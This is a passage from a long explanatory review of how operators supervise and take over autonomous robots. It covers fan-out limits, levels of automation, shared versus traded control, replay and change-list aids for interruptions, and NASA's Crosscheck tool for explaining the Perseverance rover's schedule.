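Remote drivers have a harder job because they are not in the vehicle. *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (Mutzenich, 2022) studied people who might help driverless cars from a control room. Adding a rear-view video made their awareness worse. In a separate experiment with 360-degree video, people made faster and more accurate choices with a headset than with an ordinary screen. So the time to regain awareness depends partly on the equipment.

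In the newest of these driving studies, Bazilinskyy and colleagues asked eight professional driving assessors to think aloud in real traffic jams, in a car that appeared to drive itself but was driven by a hidden human. When the car asked them to take over, the assessors wanted to know why. They also kept watching the road when the experiment allowed them to stop, so they were never very far out of the loop. Earlier tests that the paper cites found that people responded faster on real roads than in simulators, and faster still after several rides.

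Robot operators will often need longer than drivers to regain awareness, so the times for drivers do not transfer well to robots. Drivers have years of practice with roads, and most of what they need to know is visible through the windows. The operator of the battery-changing arm needs to know what it did an hour ago, which the current picture does not show. Robot operators may also have a narrow or delayed camera view, and they may not have operated that robot for months.

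The time budgets from driving research do not transfer to robots either. A common budget of 7 seconds would be needlessly tight for an arm with its brakes on, and far too short when the operator has to diagnose a problem. The general pattern in the driving results is more useful. People touch the controls before they understand the situation, some take much longer than others, and a deadline makes them hurry.

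### How many robots can one person look after?

Slow reorientation also limits how many robots an operator can supervise. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) described the limit with two quantities. Neglect time is how long the operator can ignore a robot, on average, before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then has to work with it to bring it back to its best. For identical robots that do not depend on each other, the largest number one person can manage, called the fan-out, is roughly

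fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The division gives the number of other robots the operator can visit while the first runs alone, and the 1 stands for the first robot.

Suppose that each robot can run alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. The operator can manage 120/20 + 1 = 7 robots. If the operator needs another 20 seconds at the start of every visit to work out what the robot has been doing, the interaction time becomes 40 seconds and the fan-out drops to 120/40 + 1 = 4, even though the robots are just as capable as before.

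The extra 20 seconds have to count as interaction time because the operator cannot help another robot during them. Crandall and colleagues are not entirely clear about this. They describe a "switching interval" in which the operator regains awareness while the robot's performance may still be falling. But in one passage they end neglect time only when performance starts to climb again, which would wrongly count the switching interval as neglect time. The formula would then give (120 + 20)/20 + 1 = 8 robots, implying that operators who take longer to regain awareness can handle more robots.

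They estimated both times by giving people something else to do. In one study, 40 students guided simulated robots through mazes while a computer repeatedly switched them to arithmetic or to a second robot. After 30 seconds of neglect, robots that followed a list of waypoints were still working at about 40% of capacity. Robots steered by joystick or directed one junction at a time were working at zero capacity or close to it.

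The team then used measurements from 13 people to predict how well 24 others would manage three robots at once. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes with robots that needed frequent instructions, people finished much sooner than predicted. They had spread the robots out and ignored any that had no target nearby. Their robots were therefore not independent of each other, although the formula assumes they are, and the operators could neglect some without penalty.

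Fan-out is optimistic in most other respects. In the example, visits to seven robots take 7 × 20 = 140 seconds, which fills the whole cycle, so one long visit makes all the later ones late. Several real robots can also need help at the same time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* argues that people solve complex problems one at a time, so the vehicles form a queue, and longer waits reduce the number that one person can control effectively. An overloaded operator may not realise that a vehicle needs attention.

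For an operator with several robots, waiting therefore joins the other stages in the condition for a safe takeover:

waiting + noticing + orienting + deciding + acting < time budget

A robot that requests help just after the operator has started a 20-second visit to another robot will wait nearly 20 seconds, even with no queue. The arm with an 8-second time budget would hit its obstacle before the operator had looked at it. An average of seven robots per operator makes sense only if each robot can wait safely for its turn.

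Designers may be able to help operators regain awareness faster. *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025) describes a mock disaster response in which operators had indicators that summarised the robot's surroundings. The indicators helped them change the robot's level of autonomy sooner and lowered the workload they reported.

Field trials suggest much smaller teams than the example. In *Operator interventions in autonomous off-road driving*, Scholtz, Antonishek and Young (2004) analysed how long operators took to acquire awareness before acting to rescue a semi-autonomous vehicle. In *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, Scholtz (2004) judged from intervention and awareness times that one person could control two such vehicles, in either arid or wooded terrain. Scholtz thought an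 operator could also control one vehicle while doing some other task, but that it would be a problem to keep the operator aware of what the vehicle was doing.

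## Does keeping the operator partly involved prevent the problem?

If awareness fades because the operator has too little to do, designers could leave the operator some of the work. They could automate only some of the functions in a task, an approach called an intermediate level of automation. For instance, the battery-changing arm might suggest two ways to grasp the battery and wait for the operator to pick one. They could also use shared control, in which the operator and the software move the arm together. Or the software could do the whole job but return the arm to manual control periodically, perhaps for every tenth battery.

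In Endsley and Kiris's 1995 experiment, participants who stayed partly involved in the decisions coped better when the automation failed. Later experiments suggest that the benefit depends on which part of the task people keep.

### Which part of the task should the operator keep?

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) divides a task into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. For the arm, these would be reading the gripper width, listing the possible grasps, choosing a grasp and moving the gripper. Each level of automation assigned these functions differently to the person, the computer or both. In the experiment, thirty people worked at various levels on a simulated control task that kept changing, and the automation failed several times.

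In normal running, people benefited most when the computer handled implementation, but keeping a part in implementation helped them recover from failures. Letting the computer select the option raised awareness at some levels of automation and lowered workload, but barely improved performance.

Involving the operator also didn't always help. When the person and the computer generated options together, performance was significantly worse than when either did it alone. Perhaps the benefit of comparing the computer's options with their own didn't justify the time it took people.

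In 2000, Kaber, Onal and Endsley tested several levels of automation on a telerobot, a robot controlled from a distance. In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance* (2004), Kaber and Endsley returned to a dynamic control task, where they combined intermediate levels of automation with adaptive automation, which varied who had control during the task.

In a 2014 meta-analysis, researchers put these experiments on a common scale. They ranked each experiment's conditions from least to most automated and used a statistic called Kendall's τ to compare that order with the results. A τ of 1 means that a measure rose with every increase in automation, −1 means that it fell every time, and 0 means that it had no consistent trend. Positive values in the table are favorable except under workload, where they mean that people found the work harder with more automation.

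| Experiment | Normal performance | Recovery after failure | Awareness | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car navigation, 1995 | Not included | −0.84 | −0.84 | 0 |
| Dynamic control, 1999 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Telerobot, 2000 | 0.32 | −0.41 | −0.63 | −0.78 |
| Dynamic control, 2004 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.26 | −0.60 |

In the navigation and telerobot experiments, awareness and recovery both got worse with more automation. In the two dynamic control experiments, awareness tended to rise with more automation, while recovery showed no trend. The lack of a recovery trend fits the original 1999 finding that recovery depended on which function people had given up, because ranking by the amount of automation would hide that effect. The 1999 workload figure is harder to reconcile with the original report that automating selection made the work easier. The ranking may have mixed the effect of automating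 selection with those of other changes between levels.

Three more experiments in the meta-analysis measured both recovery and awareness. Both declined in one experiment, neither changed in another, and in the third, recovery got worse with no detectable change in awareness. Low awareness is therefore probably only one of several causes of poor recovery. An operator who has been moving the arm by hand already has hold of the controls and a feel for the arm's speed, whatever their score on an awareness test.

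### A trade-off with no free middle

The whole meta-analysis covered 18 experiments, though not every experiment measured every outcome. As automation increased, normal performance improved (an average τ of 0.51), recovery worsened (−0.34) and awareness fell (−0.29). All three trends were statistically significant, though the trend in awareness only barely was. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (2021), the engineering psychologist Christopher Wickens compares the pattern to felling trees, because a taller tree lands with more force.

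Endsley and Kiris had hoped that a medium level of automation would keep most of the benefits and avoid most of the harm. The meta-analysis showed no evidence of such a level. Each increase in automation seemed to add some risk, so a designer who chooses a medium level accepts moderate harm along with moderate benefits.

The risk seemed to rise most when automation went from helping people understand a situation to choosing what to do about it. On the arm, this is the difference between software that reports that the gripper is narrower than the handle and software that decides to retry the grasp. In six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the average τ for recovery was −0.90. The proposed explanation is that people remember what they work out themselves better than what they are given.

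Only two of those six experiments appear to have measured recovery, so the figure of −0.90 is less decisive than it looks. The explanation also fits poorly with the 1999 experiment, in which automating the choice raised awareness, and it was giving up the implementation that hurt recovery. The meta-analysts recommended keeping people involved in both choosing and implementing actions where recovery is a serious concern. This advice is cautious, but following it would leave a robot arm with little autonomy, because the operator would choose the actions and help carry them out.

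The awareness result is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers counted both direct tests of awareness, such as SAGAT, and errors that low awareness might explain, such as following the automation's bad advice. Dekker's objection applies to the errors, since an error cannot show that poor awareness caused it.

### A robot arm that failed

Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested the trade-off on a simulated robot arm in space. The 36 participants acted as payload specialists and moved the arm to a series of targets. One automated aid recommended which camera to use, and another helped control the arm's path. The experimenters varied how much each aid did, from supplying information towards taking over the action. In some runs the path aid failed, and in others a separate aid for avoiding hazards failed.

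Each further stage of automation improved performance and lowered workload while the automation worked, but the consequences were severe when it failed. Li and colleagues recommended a medium stage because it gave enough help in normal operation and avoided potentially catastrophic results after a failure.

Of the 18 experiments, this one is the most relevant to an operator taking over a robot arm. The meta-analysis already included it, and Li and Wickens worked on both, so it is not independent support for the meta-analysis. But it shows the pattern in a task where people have to judge an arm's position through cameras, rather than choose routes or watch gauges.

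The same project suggests that people may have done badly because of where they looked. *Validating a Model of Automation Supporting the Robotic Arm Controller* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2013) describes a computer model of the operator that predicted the response to a failure from where the operator looked. Data from human operators supported its predictions. If gaze matters this much, designers might prevent some failed takeovers by getting operators to look at the right display at the right time, without giving them more of the work.

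### Would professionals show the same pattern?

David Kaber himself came to doubt how useful levels of automation were to designers, partly because individual experiments gave inconsistent results. Jamieson and Skraaning went further, questioning whether the evidence supports any prediction about complex work. They accepted that the meta-analysts had used reasonable criteria to choose the 18 experiments, but criticized the experiments available to choose from. Students were the participants in all but four of the 18, and only three used experts.

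Testing more students would not satisfy them, because they hold, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, that simple and complex technologies differ in kind and that a complex system's behaviour emerges from the interaction of its parts in ways nobody can predict. They would rather start by observing realistic work and draw design principles from those observations.

In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) replied to Kaber by defending the trade-off and arguing that designers could use the model if they simplified it in some respects and elaborated it in others. This reply answers the complaint about usefulness better than the one about evidence. The meta-analysts had also checked whether participants' experience changed the trade-off and found that it did not, but they had only three experiments with experts, which is too few to settle the matter.

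Evidence from experienced operators does not clearly support either side. In *Performance, workload, and situation awareness in manual and automation-aided rendezvous and docking*, Du, Niu and colleagues (2019) compared manual spacecraft docking with docking aided by automation. Automation was associated with lower workload and higher situation awareness, and both were associated with better docking. But Du and colleagues also concluded that automation can harm several aspects of highly experienced operators' performance.

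Research on driving may explain why awareness sometimes rises. According to de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, automation can improve awareness when drivers have a reason to keep watching the road, probably because they no longer have to attend to steering. But *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that drivers who took up other tasks were less aware than when driving manually, even with adaptive cruise control, which manages the speed but leaves the steering to the driver.

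Staying partly involved the whole time did not protect those drivers. Results for newer partly automated cars are also mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier studies with conflicting findings on how partial automation affects workload and how often drivers look away from the road.

The level of automation may therefore matter less than what people do with the attention it frees. An operator who watches only one arm might know more about it when the software moves it, but one who uses the time to look after five other robots will probably know less. The trade-off therefore seems likely to hold for the second operator, though its size among professionals is unknown.

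### Should the operator keep a hand on the controls?

In haptic shared control, the software pushes on the joystick, stylus or steering wheel that the operator is holding. The operator can feel which way the software is pushing and can give way or push back. Three researchers with links to Delft University of Technology have debated for a decade whether this is better than trading control. De Winter and colleagues set out the debate as it applies to cars, with each of them writing under his own name.

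David Abbink argues for shared control, in which the driver holds the wheel and steers together with the automation. The driver then feels what the automation is doing all the time, including when it reaches its limits, whereas a driver who only watches gets this information from lights and warnings. Sharing control should therefore keep the driver aware of both the road and the automation's mode. His best evidence is a simulator experiment in which the sensors failed without warning just before a bend. Drivers sharing control stayed in their lane, while all those who had left the driving to the automation went off the road.

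Joost de Winter, who prefers traded control, replies that a complete and silent failure just before a bend is very rare. He also thinks that haptic feedback can itself cause mode confusion. The wheel pushes only when the driver departs from the software's path, so a driver who follows that path exactly may feel nothing. Likewise, if a robot arm operator's stylus moves freely, the operator cannot tell by feel whether the movement matches the software's path or the software has switched itself off. Cars sold with this kind of assistance also need status lights and warnings, which shared control was supposed to make less necessary.

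The third author, Bastiaan Petermeijer, considers it plausible that holding the wheel keeps drivers aware, but finds little evidence for it. After a long drive, they might hold the wheel without paying attention. This seems to be the most serious doubt about shared control as a remedy. In the bend experiment, drivers who were holding the wheel corrected the car faster, but they might have done so by reflex, without understanding what had failed.

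The three agree in the end that the choice depends on the environment. They prefer traded control where the driver gets plenty of warning, as Abbink's 2018 paper on shared control does, and they add that conditions should be simple and the vehicle able to bring itself to a safe state. They prefer shared control where conditions are more complex and the automation's limits unclear. By this reasoning, an arm that can stop and wait over an open bay has little need for shared control, but one pushing a part into a tight socket may need it. The three describe their comparison as hypothetical, and few experiments have tested the two arrangements side by side.

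### Opening a drawer and sorting objects

Hofland's master's thesis at Delft, *Evaluating trading and sharing control for constraint motion tasks* (2018), compared three ways of controlling a simulated care robot. Twelve people used its remote arm to open a drawer under manual control, with haptic shared control, and with automation that they could interrupt by pressing the space bar. In half of the automated and shared-control trials, the software had the drawer's position wrong by 4 centimetres, enough to make the gripper miss the handle or jam.

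| Condition | Average time to open the drawer | Average contact with the tabletop |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 6.7 s | 0.3 s |
| Shared, position right | 4.8 s | 0.2 s |
| Traded, position right | 4.8 s | 0.0 s |
| Shared, position wrong | 6.2 s | 0.4 s |
| Traded, position wrong | 9.3 s | 1.4 s |

When the software was right, traded control was as fast as shared control and put less than a third of the peak force on the drawer. When the software was wrong, traded control took about 50% longer, and the gripper pressed against the tabletop for roughly four times as long. Hofland attributed the long contact to operators being out of the loop and slow to recognise the collision.

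That may be right, but the experiment did not measure awareness. Under traded control, an operator who saw the collision at once still had to decide to interrupt, press the space bar and start moving the arm, while one who was sharing control could just pull away. The camera views also gave little sense of depth, and people guiding an arm can feel a collision they cannot see. A display of contact force might have helped the traded group just as much. On the other hand, these operators were watching closely and knew the software was often wrong, so the delay would probably be longer with a reliable robot.

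Lin, Unni Krishnan and Li (2023), in *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested a different division of labour on a real robot arm. Thirteen people sorted three coloured objects into boxes while watching through cameras. Under manual control, they did everything themselves. In the "shared" version, they moved the arm close to an object and pressed a button, and the software did the precise grasping or placing. In the "supervisory" version, the software did the whole job, and the person confirmed its actions and corrected its mistakes. Because the person and the software took turns, even the shared version would not count as shared control under Abbink's definition and is closer to an intermediate level of automation.

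With reliable software, the supervisory version was easily the best on speed and workload, and 12 of the 13 participants preferred it. Participants also paid less attention when using it, looking at the relevant parts of the screen for 48% of the task, compared with 63% in the shared version and 71% under manual control.

Lin and colleagues then made the software choose the wrong object or box, or miss a grasp or a placement, one to three times in every six actions. The supervisors failed in 7 of 78 trials and the people in the shared version failed in 5 of 78, a difference that could easily be chance. If awareness had depended on involvement, the supervisors should have let many more mistakes through.

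This result counts against the idea that people have to do some of the moving to catch a robot's errors, but only under favourable conditions. The trials were short, and participants knew that each would contain at least one error. Confirming the software's actions also gave the supervisors a regular reason to check, much as the consensual level did in Endsley and Kiris's experiment. Looking at the right part of a screen does not guarantee understanding, and some participants said they felt more engaged and better able to detect errors in the shared version.

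People don't necessarily choose more involvement when they need it. When errors were frequent, five of the 13 participants preferred manual control, but five still preferred the supervisory version. One liked more autonomy even from an unreliable robot because it left time for other duties. Operators who can choose their level of involvement may therefore choose the one that leaves them least prepared to take over.

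### Taking the controls from time to time

With periodic manual control, the software works alone most of the time and the operator regularly does the whole job, so individual tasks don't have to be divided between them. This is a form of adaptive automation, in which the division of labour changes over time. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* describes two purposes for it: to improve the operator's performance in general, and to make the operator a better monitor during the automated periods.

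Skill is the easier of the two to justify. In a 1958 experiment that de Winter and colleagues recount, people learned to keep a model aeroplane level and on target, then did not practise for a year or more. They were worse when they returned, but regained their old standard in about 15 minutes. A robot operator who had to take over at once would not have those 15 minutes, so a short monthly practice session might be well worth the time. In 2017, US regulators similarly advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allow.

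People forget procedures made up of separate steps faster than they forget how to steer. The pilot near Nogales could still handle an aircraft, but he left out a step when he changed consoles. Practice sessions that start after someone else has put the arm in manual mode would miss this problem, so operators should practise changing modes as well as driving the arm.

It is less clear that regular practice keeps operators aware of what the robot is doing. The 2004 experiment combined levels of automation with periods of manual control, but the values in the table describe only the effect of the levels. A practice session at ten o'clock would show the operator which batteries the arm had changed by then, but that knowledge would be two hours old if the arm failed at noon.

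Each return to manual control is also a takeover and carries the same risks. Hainley's pilots lost some awareness when they took over the lunar lander, and an operator who takes control of the arm only for practice might cause a collision that the software would have avoided. The schedule should therefore avoid delicate steps. It could follow the phases of the task, so that the operator takes over only after the arm has put a battery down and moved clear of the bay.

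### The price in attention

All three kinds of involvement use time that the operator could spend on other robots. In Lin and colleagues' first experiment, people looked at the relevant parts of the screen for about 82 seconds per task under manual control, 52 in the shared version and 21 in the supervisory one (estimated by multiplying the average task length by the share of it spent looking). A supervisor could in principle watch more than twice as many robots as someone using the shared version, although the free time comes in short gaps and switching between robots takes time.

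Haptic shared control takes the most operator time, because the operator has to keep hold of the controls. Hofland points out that each robot then needs its own operator. A robot that needs a hand on the stylus has a neglect time of zero, so its fan-out is 1.

An intermediate level of involvement demands less of the operator, but still sharply reduces the number of robots one person can manage. In the earlier example, that number was seven. If each robot asked for consent every 40 seconds instead of working alone for 120 seconds, and the operator still needed 20 seconds to understand and answer each request, the number would fall to 40/20 + 1 = 3. An operator who tried to keep all seven would have to approve requests without checking them, which would defeat the purpose of asking.

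The time needed for periodic manual control is easier to plan. Five minutes an hour with each of seven robots would take 35 minutes of every hour, which that operator does not have. Five minutes a week with each would be feasible and would maintain skill, but would do little for situation awareness.

Shared control is therefore easiest to justify for short steps in which a failure would leave no time for a takeover, such as fitting the new battery into its socket. The arm could do the rest of the job alone and stop safely when it needed help. An operator who had been busy elsewhere would then have to find out what the arm had done.

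## How can an operator find out what happened while nobody was watching?

An operator who returns to a robot needs to know what it did while they were away as well as its current state. Kristen Stubbs, Pamela Hinds and David Wettergreen studied how this need changes with autonomy in *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction* (2007). Over two years they followed Zoë, a rover that searched for life in Chile's Atacama Desert. The scientists worked in Pittsburgh and knew the rover mainly through the data it sent back, while engineers accompanied it in the desert. Stubbs and her colleagues observed both groups, so they could compare what the scientists believed the rover had done with what it had actually done.

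When Zoë had little autonomy, the scientists' misunderstandings came mostly from missing context, such as what surrounded the rover when it took a measurement. As it became more autonomous, they had trouble working out why it had acted as it did. The operator of the battery-changing arm might likewise ask at first which battery is in view, and later why the arm skipped the third one. A better camera could let the operator answer the first question, but the answer to the second depends on what information the software had when it made the choice.

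This study observed only one project, and the scientists gained experience over the two years while the rover changed, so the study cannot isolate the effect of autonomy. The pattern is still plausible, because a robot that follows a fixed list of commands makes few decisions that need explaining.

### Replaying the last few seconds

The simplest way to show an operator what happened is to play it back. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tried this with three robots that built a square frame from four beams and four connectors. One robot held a connector still, the second pushed a beam into it, and the third, called the Roving Eye, watched through two cameras. The software stored the last few seconds of data and could replay them when the robots requested help.

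In *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly*, Sellner, Heger and colleagues tested how much data to store and which kinds. They showed 32 people recordings of attempts to insert a beam. After each recording, the participant chose which of seven errors had made the robots ask for help.

The clips lasted 5, 10 or 20 seconds, and a fourth version was a still picture. Participants saw them on one of four displays. The most basic showed video from one of the Roving Eye's cameras. The others added a simple drawing of the beam and connector, two more camera views, or both.

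That made 16 combinations of clip length and display. Each participant worked with four of them and made six diagnoses with each, so every combination got 48 diagnoses from eight people. Between trials they played a video game, which took their minds off the robots as other duties would. Before the trials, they read about the task and saw one example of each error in a 20-second clip with every display switched on.

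People diagnosed the error fastest with clips of 5 or 10 seconds, significantly faster than with the still picture or the 20-second clip. Accuracy increased with clip length and was highest at 20 seconds. The table shows how the displays compared with a single camera view.

| Display | Time to diagnose | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One camera and the drawing | No significant difference | No significant difference |
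| Three cameras | Slower | Higher |
| Three cameras and the drawing | Slower | Higher |

Sellner and colleagues suspected that people needed time to combine several raw videos into one picture of the scene, while the drawing took little effort to read. They acknowledged that they had no direct proof.

The team had reported a different accuracy result for the same experiment at a conference a few months earlier. The abstract of *Attaining Situational Awareness for Sliding Autonomy* (Sellner, Hiatt and colleagues, 2006) gives 10 seconds of three video feeds as the most accurate combination, whereas the journal article gives 20 seconds as the most accurate length. The abstract may refer to the best single combination, and the article to the best length across all displays. The discrepancy matters little in practice, because the journal article reports no significant difference in accuracy between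 10 and 20 seconds. A 10-second clip therefore looks like a reasonable compromise for this task, though a larger experiment might show that the longer clip is better.

### Was the short clip really faster?

Timing began when the clip started, but participants could not answer until it ended. Someone who recognised the error 6 seconds into a 20-second clip had to wait another 14. The longest clip's disadvantage is therefore partly due to this rule. If participants had been able to stop the playback, they might have done as well with the 20-second clip as with the shorter ones.

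The clips' advantage over the still picture is more convincing, because people who saw a clip had to watch for 10 seconds before answering. Even so, they answered sooner on average than people who saw a still picture, who could answer immediately. Seeing the movement must have saved them more than 10 seconds of thinking.

The trial also ended at the diagnosis, so nobody had to take control of a robot. Sellner and colleagues pointed out that a wrong diagnosis could waste time on the wrong repair. A simple formula includes that cost:

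expected delay = t + (1 − p) × c

The expected delay is t + (1 − p)c, where t is the time to diagnose, p is the chance of being right, and c is the time lost after a wrong diagnosis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators who watch a short clip take 15 seconds to reach a diagnosis and are right 70% of the time. With a long clip, they take 25 seconds and are right 85% of the time. The short clip is better if a wrong diagnosis wastes 30 seconds, with an expected delay of 24 seconds against 29.5, but the long clip is better if it wastes two minutes, at 43 seconds against 51. The operator should probably watch the longer clip when a wrong move could break something.

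Participants also knew the answer was one of seven errors they had already seen. A real operator may face an error nobody has seen, and would then have to explain what is on the screen instead of matching it to an example. However, Sellner and colleagues thought experts might need less footage than these newcomers.

A clip of the last few seconds won't show the cause of a problem if the cause came earlier. In Bredereke and Lankenau's small machine, the input that changed the mode came two steps before the first surprising output. If the battery-changing arm put a battery down in the wrong place, its gripper might miss the handle an hour later because the handle wasn't where it should be. A 10-second clip might show the gripper missing, but not the arm misplacing the battery.

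### A list of changes

A faster replay could cover a longer absence. St. John, Smallman and Manes tested this in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, using a simulation of naval air defence. In that job, a person watches many moving objects, much as the supervisor of a fleet of robots does.

St. John and colleagues asked 35 members of the public to watch a map with about 50 aircraft and report significant changes, such as a sudden descent or a turn towards their own ship. Each person completed three 15-minute scenarios with an average of 36 such changes. Five times in each scenario, the screen went blank without warning for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept moving. Each of five groups had a different aid.

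| Aid | What it showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | The current map and aircraft data | Many changes missed |
| Replay | The missed period at 20 times normal speed | Slower than no aid on the harder changes; many missed |
| Replay with markers | The same, with a mark on each aircraft as it changed | Fewer missed than with plain replay |
| Markers only | A mark on each changed aircraft until the person reported it | Few missed, but the most wrong reports |
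| Change list | A table of changes, linked to the map | Fastest; none missed; fewest wrong reports |

The list gave the time of each change, the aircraft's number and a short description. Clicking on a line highlighted the aircraft on the map. People who had the list reported changes 57% faster than people with no aid. After an interruption, they averaged 10 seconds per change. The plain replay group averaged 32 seconds and reported only half of the changes.

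People easily overlook changes when they are looking elsewhere, and speeding up the replay doesn't prevent this. At 20 times normal speed, a two-minute gap replays in 6 seconds, during which five or six of the 50 aircraft might change. Some changes were also hard to see on any replay of the map because the aircraft symbols did not show altitude.

The replay groups never seemed to notice that the tool wasn't helping. The plain replay group used it more than 30 times per scenario, although there were only five interruptions, and used it as often in the last scenario as in the first. Designers therefore shouldn't choose a replay tool just because operators like it.

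The group that had only markers knew which aircraft had changed but often guessed wrong about how. Similarly, an operator who saw only a warning light on a robot arm's gripper would know that something had happened to the gripper, but might wrongly assume that it had missed the battery rather than dropped it.

This is strong evidence against fast replay for busy scenes, but weaker evidence for the list. Participants had to report changes, and the list gave them nearly the whole answer. The computer also detected significant changes without error, because the experimenters had defined in advance which ones counted. Two of the three researchers had developed the list.

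A robot's software can log only what it detects. If the sensor that measures the gripper width is faulty, the log may record that the arm removed a battery that is still in its socket. Video of the same moment would show the battery still there. It is useful to keep both kinds of record because they fail in different ways.

The result is compatible with that of Sellner and colleagues, who compared replay with a still picture rather than a list. Their participants also watched only one beam and one connector, at normal speed. Replay seems useful when the operator knows where to look, and a list when many things may have changed.

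### A timeline for four drones

Scott, Mercier and colleagues, in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tried to combine a replay with a text list. They thought that St. John and colleagues' replay had failed partly because it highlighted no events and did not let users choose which ones to watch. They also expected people to lose time matching list entries to objects on a map.

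Their alternative was a timeline on a separate screen, with a row of icons for each of four simulated drones and further rows for threats and targets. One group could click an icon to see the map as it had looked at that point on the timeline. A second group could also replay any stretch of time at about ten times normal speed. A third group had no timeline. All three groups had a message log that highlighted critical events in red, so the experiment tested whether a timeline adds anything to the log.

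Nine students took part. During a 35-minute mission, each left the room six times for about two minutes to look up places on an online map. When they returned, they had to deal with whatever had happened. Sometimes only one action made sense, but at other times the best action depended on the recent past. For example, if a threat had drifted south onto a drone's route while the student was away, the drone should go round it to the north.

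Participants with a timeline detected 90% of events, and those without one detected 75%. Recovery times did not differ significantly (p = 0.632). The timeline didn't lead to measurably better decisions when the best action depended on the past (p = 0.816), which is where it should have helped most. Scott and colleagues reported a significant improvement in the simple decisions at a lenient threshold of 0.1, but their p-value of 0.102 is slightly above it.

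The experiment divided nine people among three conditions, so it could have missed quite a large benefit. The participants' experience with the timeline is more informative than the statistics. They found it cluttered. They relied on the threat and target icons when making decisions, and looked at the drone status icons only when the experimenter asked for a full report of events. They also had trouble relating past events to the current map. Scott and colleagues recommended showing only events relevant to the operator's goals.

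For the battery-changing arm, such a timeline would show each battery moved, each failed grasp and each change of mode, but not the routine switches between skills.

### Explaining why the rover skipped an activity

An operator can see from a list that a robot skipped an activity, but may still ask why, as Zoë's scientists did. The most developed tools for answering this come from NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021 and works for long periods without contact with its operators.

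Earlier Mars rovers mostly followed a timetable that people had prepared. Since October 2023, software on board Perseverance has scheduled the rover's activities. Operators send it activities with constraints, such as the earliest and latest start times. According to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026), the rover revises its schedule an average of 16 times a day, and by December 2025 it had worked this way for more than 700 Martian days. An earlier talk with the same title (Chien, 2025) lists the events that trigger a revision, including the rover waking up, an activity failing, and an activity ending earlier or later than planned.

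*Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes Crosscheck, the mission's explanation tool. The scheduler assigns times to activities in order of priority and never moves an activity afterwards. If no suitable time remains for an activity, the scheduler leaves it out. Crosscheck then looks for the point at which the activity could no longer be scheduled and the constraints that prevented it.

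Crosscheck finds the step at which the missing activity first fails to fit by repeated halving. Suppose the activity is 32nd in order of priority. Crosscheck runs the scheduler again with only about half of the more important activities. If the missing activity now fits, the obstacle must be in the half that Crosscheck left out; otherwise, the obstacle is in the half that remains. About five runs are enough, whereas adding the activities one at a time could take more than 30.

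The method relies on the scheduler never moving an activity it has placed, so each addition normally leaves less room for the rest. The exception is when an activity needs another one to happen first, for example to stow the drill. If Crosscheck left that other activity out of a trial run, the dependent activity would fail for that reason alone. Crosscheck therefore ignores such a requirement until the trial includes every higher-priority activity that could satisfy it.

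To find the conflicting constraints, Crosscheck works out when each of them would allow the activity to run. If V₁ is the set of times that the first constraint allows, V₂ the set that the second allows, and so on, the activity can run only during

V₁ ∩ V₂ ∩ … ∩ Vₙ

which means the times that all the sets have in common. If there are none, Crosscheck checks each constraint alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and stops at the smallest group with no time in common. In realistic plans, Agrawal and colleagues had never needed to go beyond three.

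Here is an invented example in which the rover fails to take a picture.

| Constraint on the picture | Times it allows |
|---|---|
| The scientists' time window | 10:00 to 12:00 |
| The drive must be over | After 12:30 |
| The camera must be free | 9:00 to 13:00 |

Each constraint on its own allows some time. The camera is free during part of the scientists' window and for half an hour after the drive. But the window closes before the drive ends, so Crosscheck would report the window and the drive as the cause. The operators would know that the camera wasn't the problem, and they could extend the window or schedule the drive earlier.

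An activity can pass this test and still fail for lack of energy, which may have no single cause. Crosscheck lets the operator click on a time and see what had used energy before it, with the largest user first. In one of Agrawal and colleagues' examples, the largest was heating in preparation for driving, which had used about 75 times as much as keeping the rover awake. The scheduler adds that heating automatically, so no scientist had asked for it directly. However, the list also included energy that the rover had used before its battery was last full, even though that could not have caused the shortage.

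When an activity does get a place, Crosscheck shows the same allowed times and the schedule as it stood at that step. The operator can see which times were open but isn't told why the scheduler chose one of them. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*, warned that people might expect the planner to save heat and power cleverly, and be surprised by how "dumb" it was. The mission team partly addressed this by training operators to expect that nine activities out of ten would start as early as their constraints allowed, even when that wasted energy. An operator who knows this rule has fewer of the scheduler's choices to puzzle over.

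The evidence that Crosscheck helps people comes from weekly sessions during its development, in which the mission's science planners used it to diagnose failures. Agrawal and colleagues report that the planners could usually tell what to change just by reading the notes on the failed activity. Some found the scheduling terms unfamiliar, and they needed to know that the scheduler worked in order of priority. The paper gives no error rates, times or comparison with planners who worked without the tool.

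### From the planned schedule to what really ran

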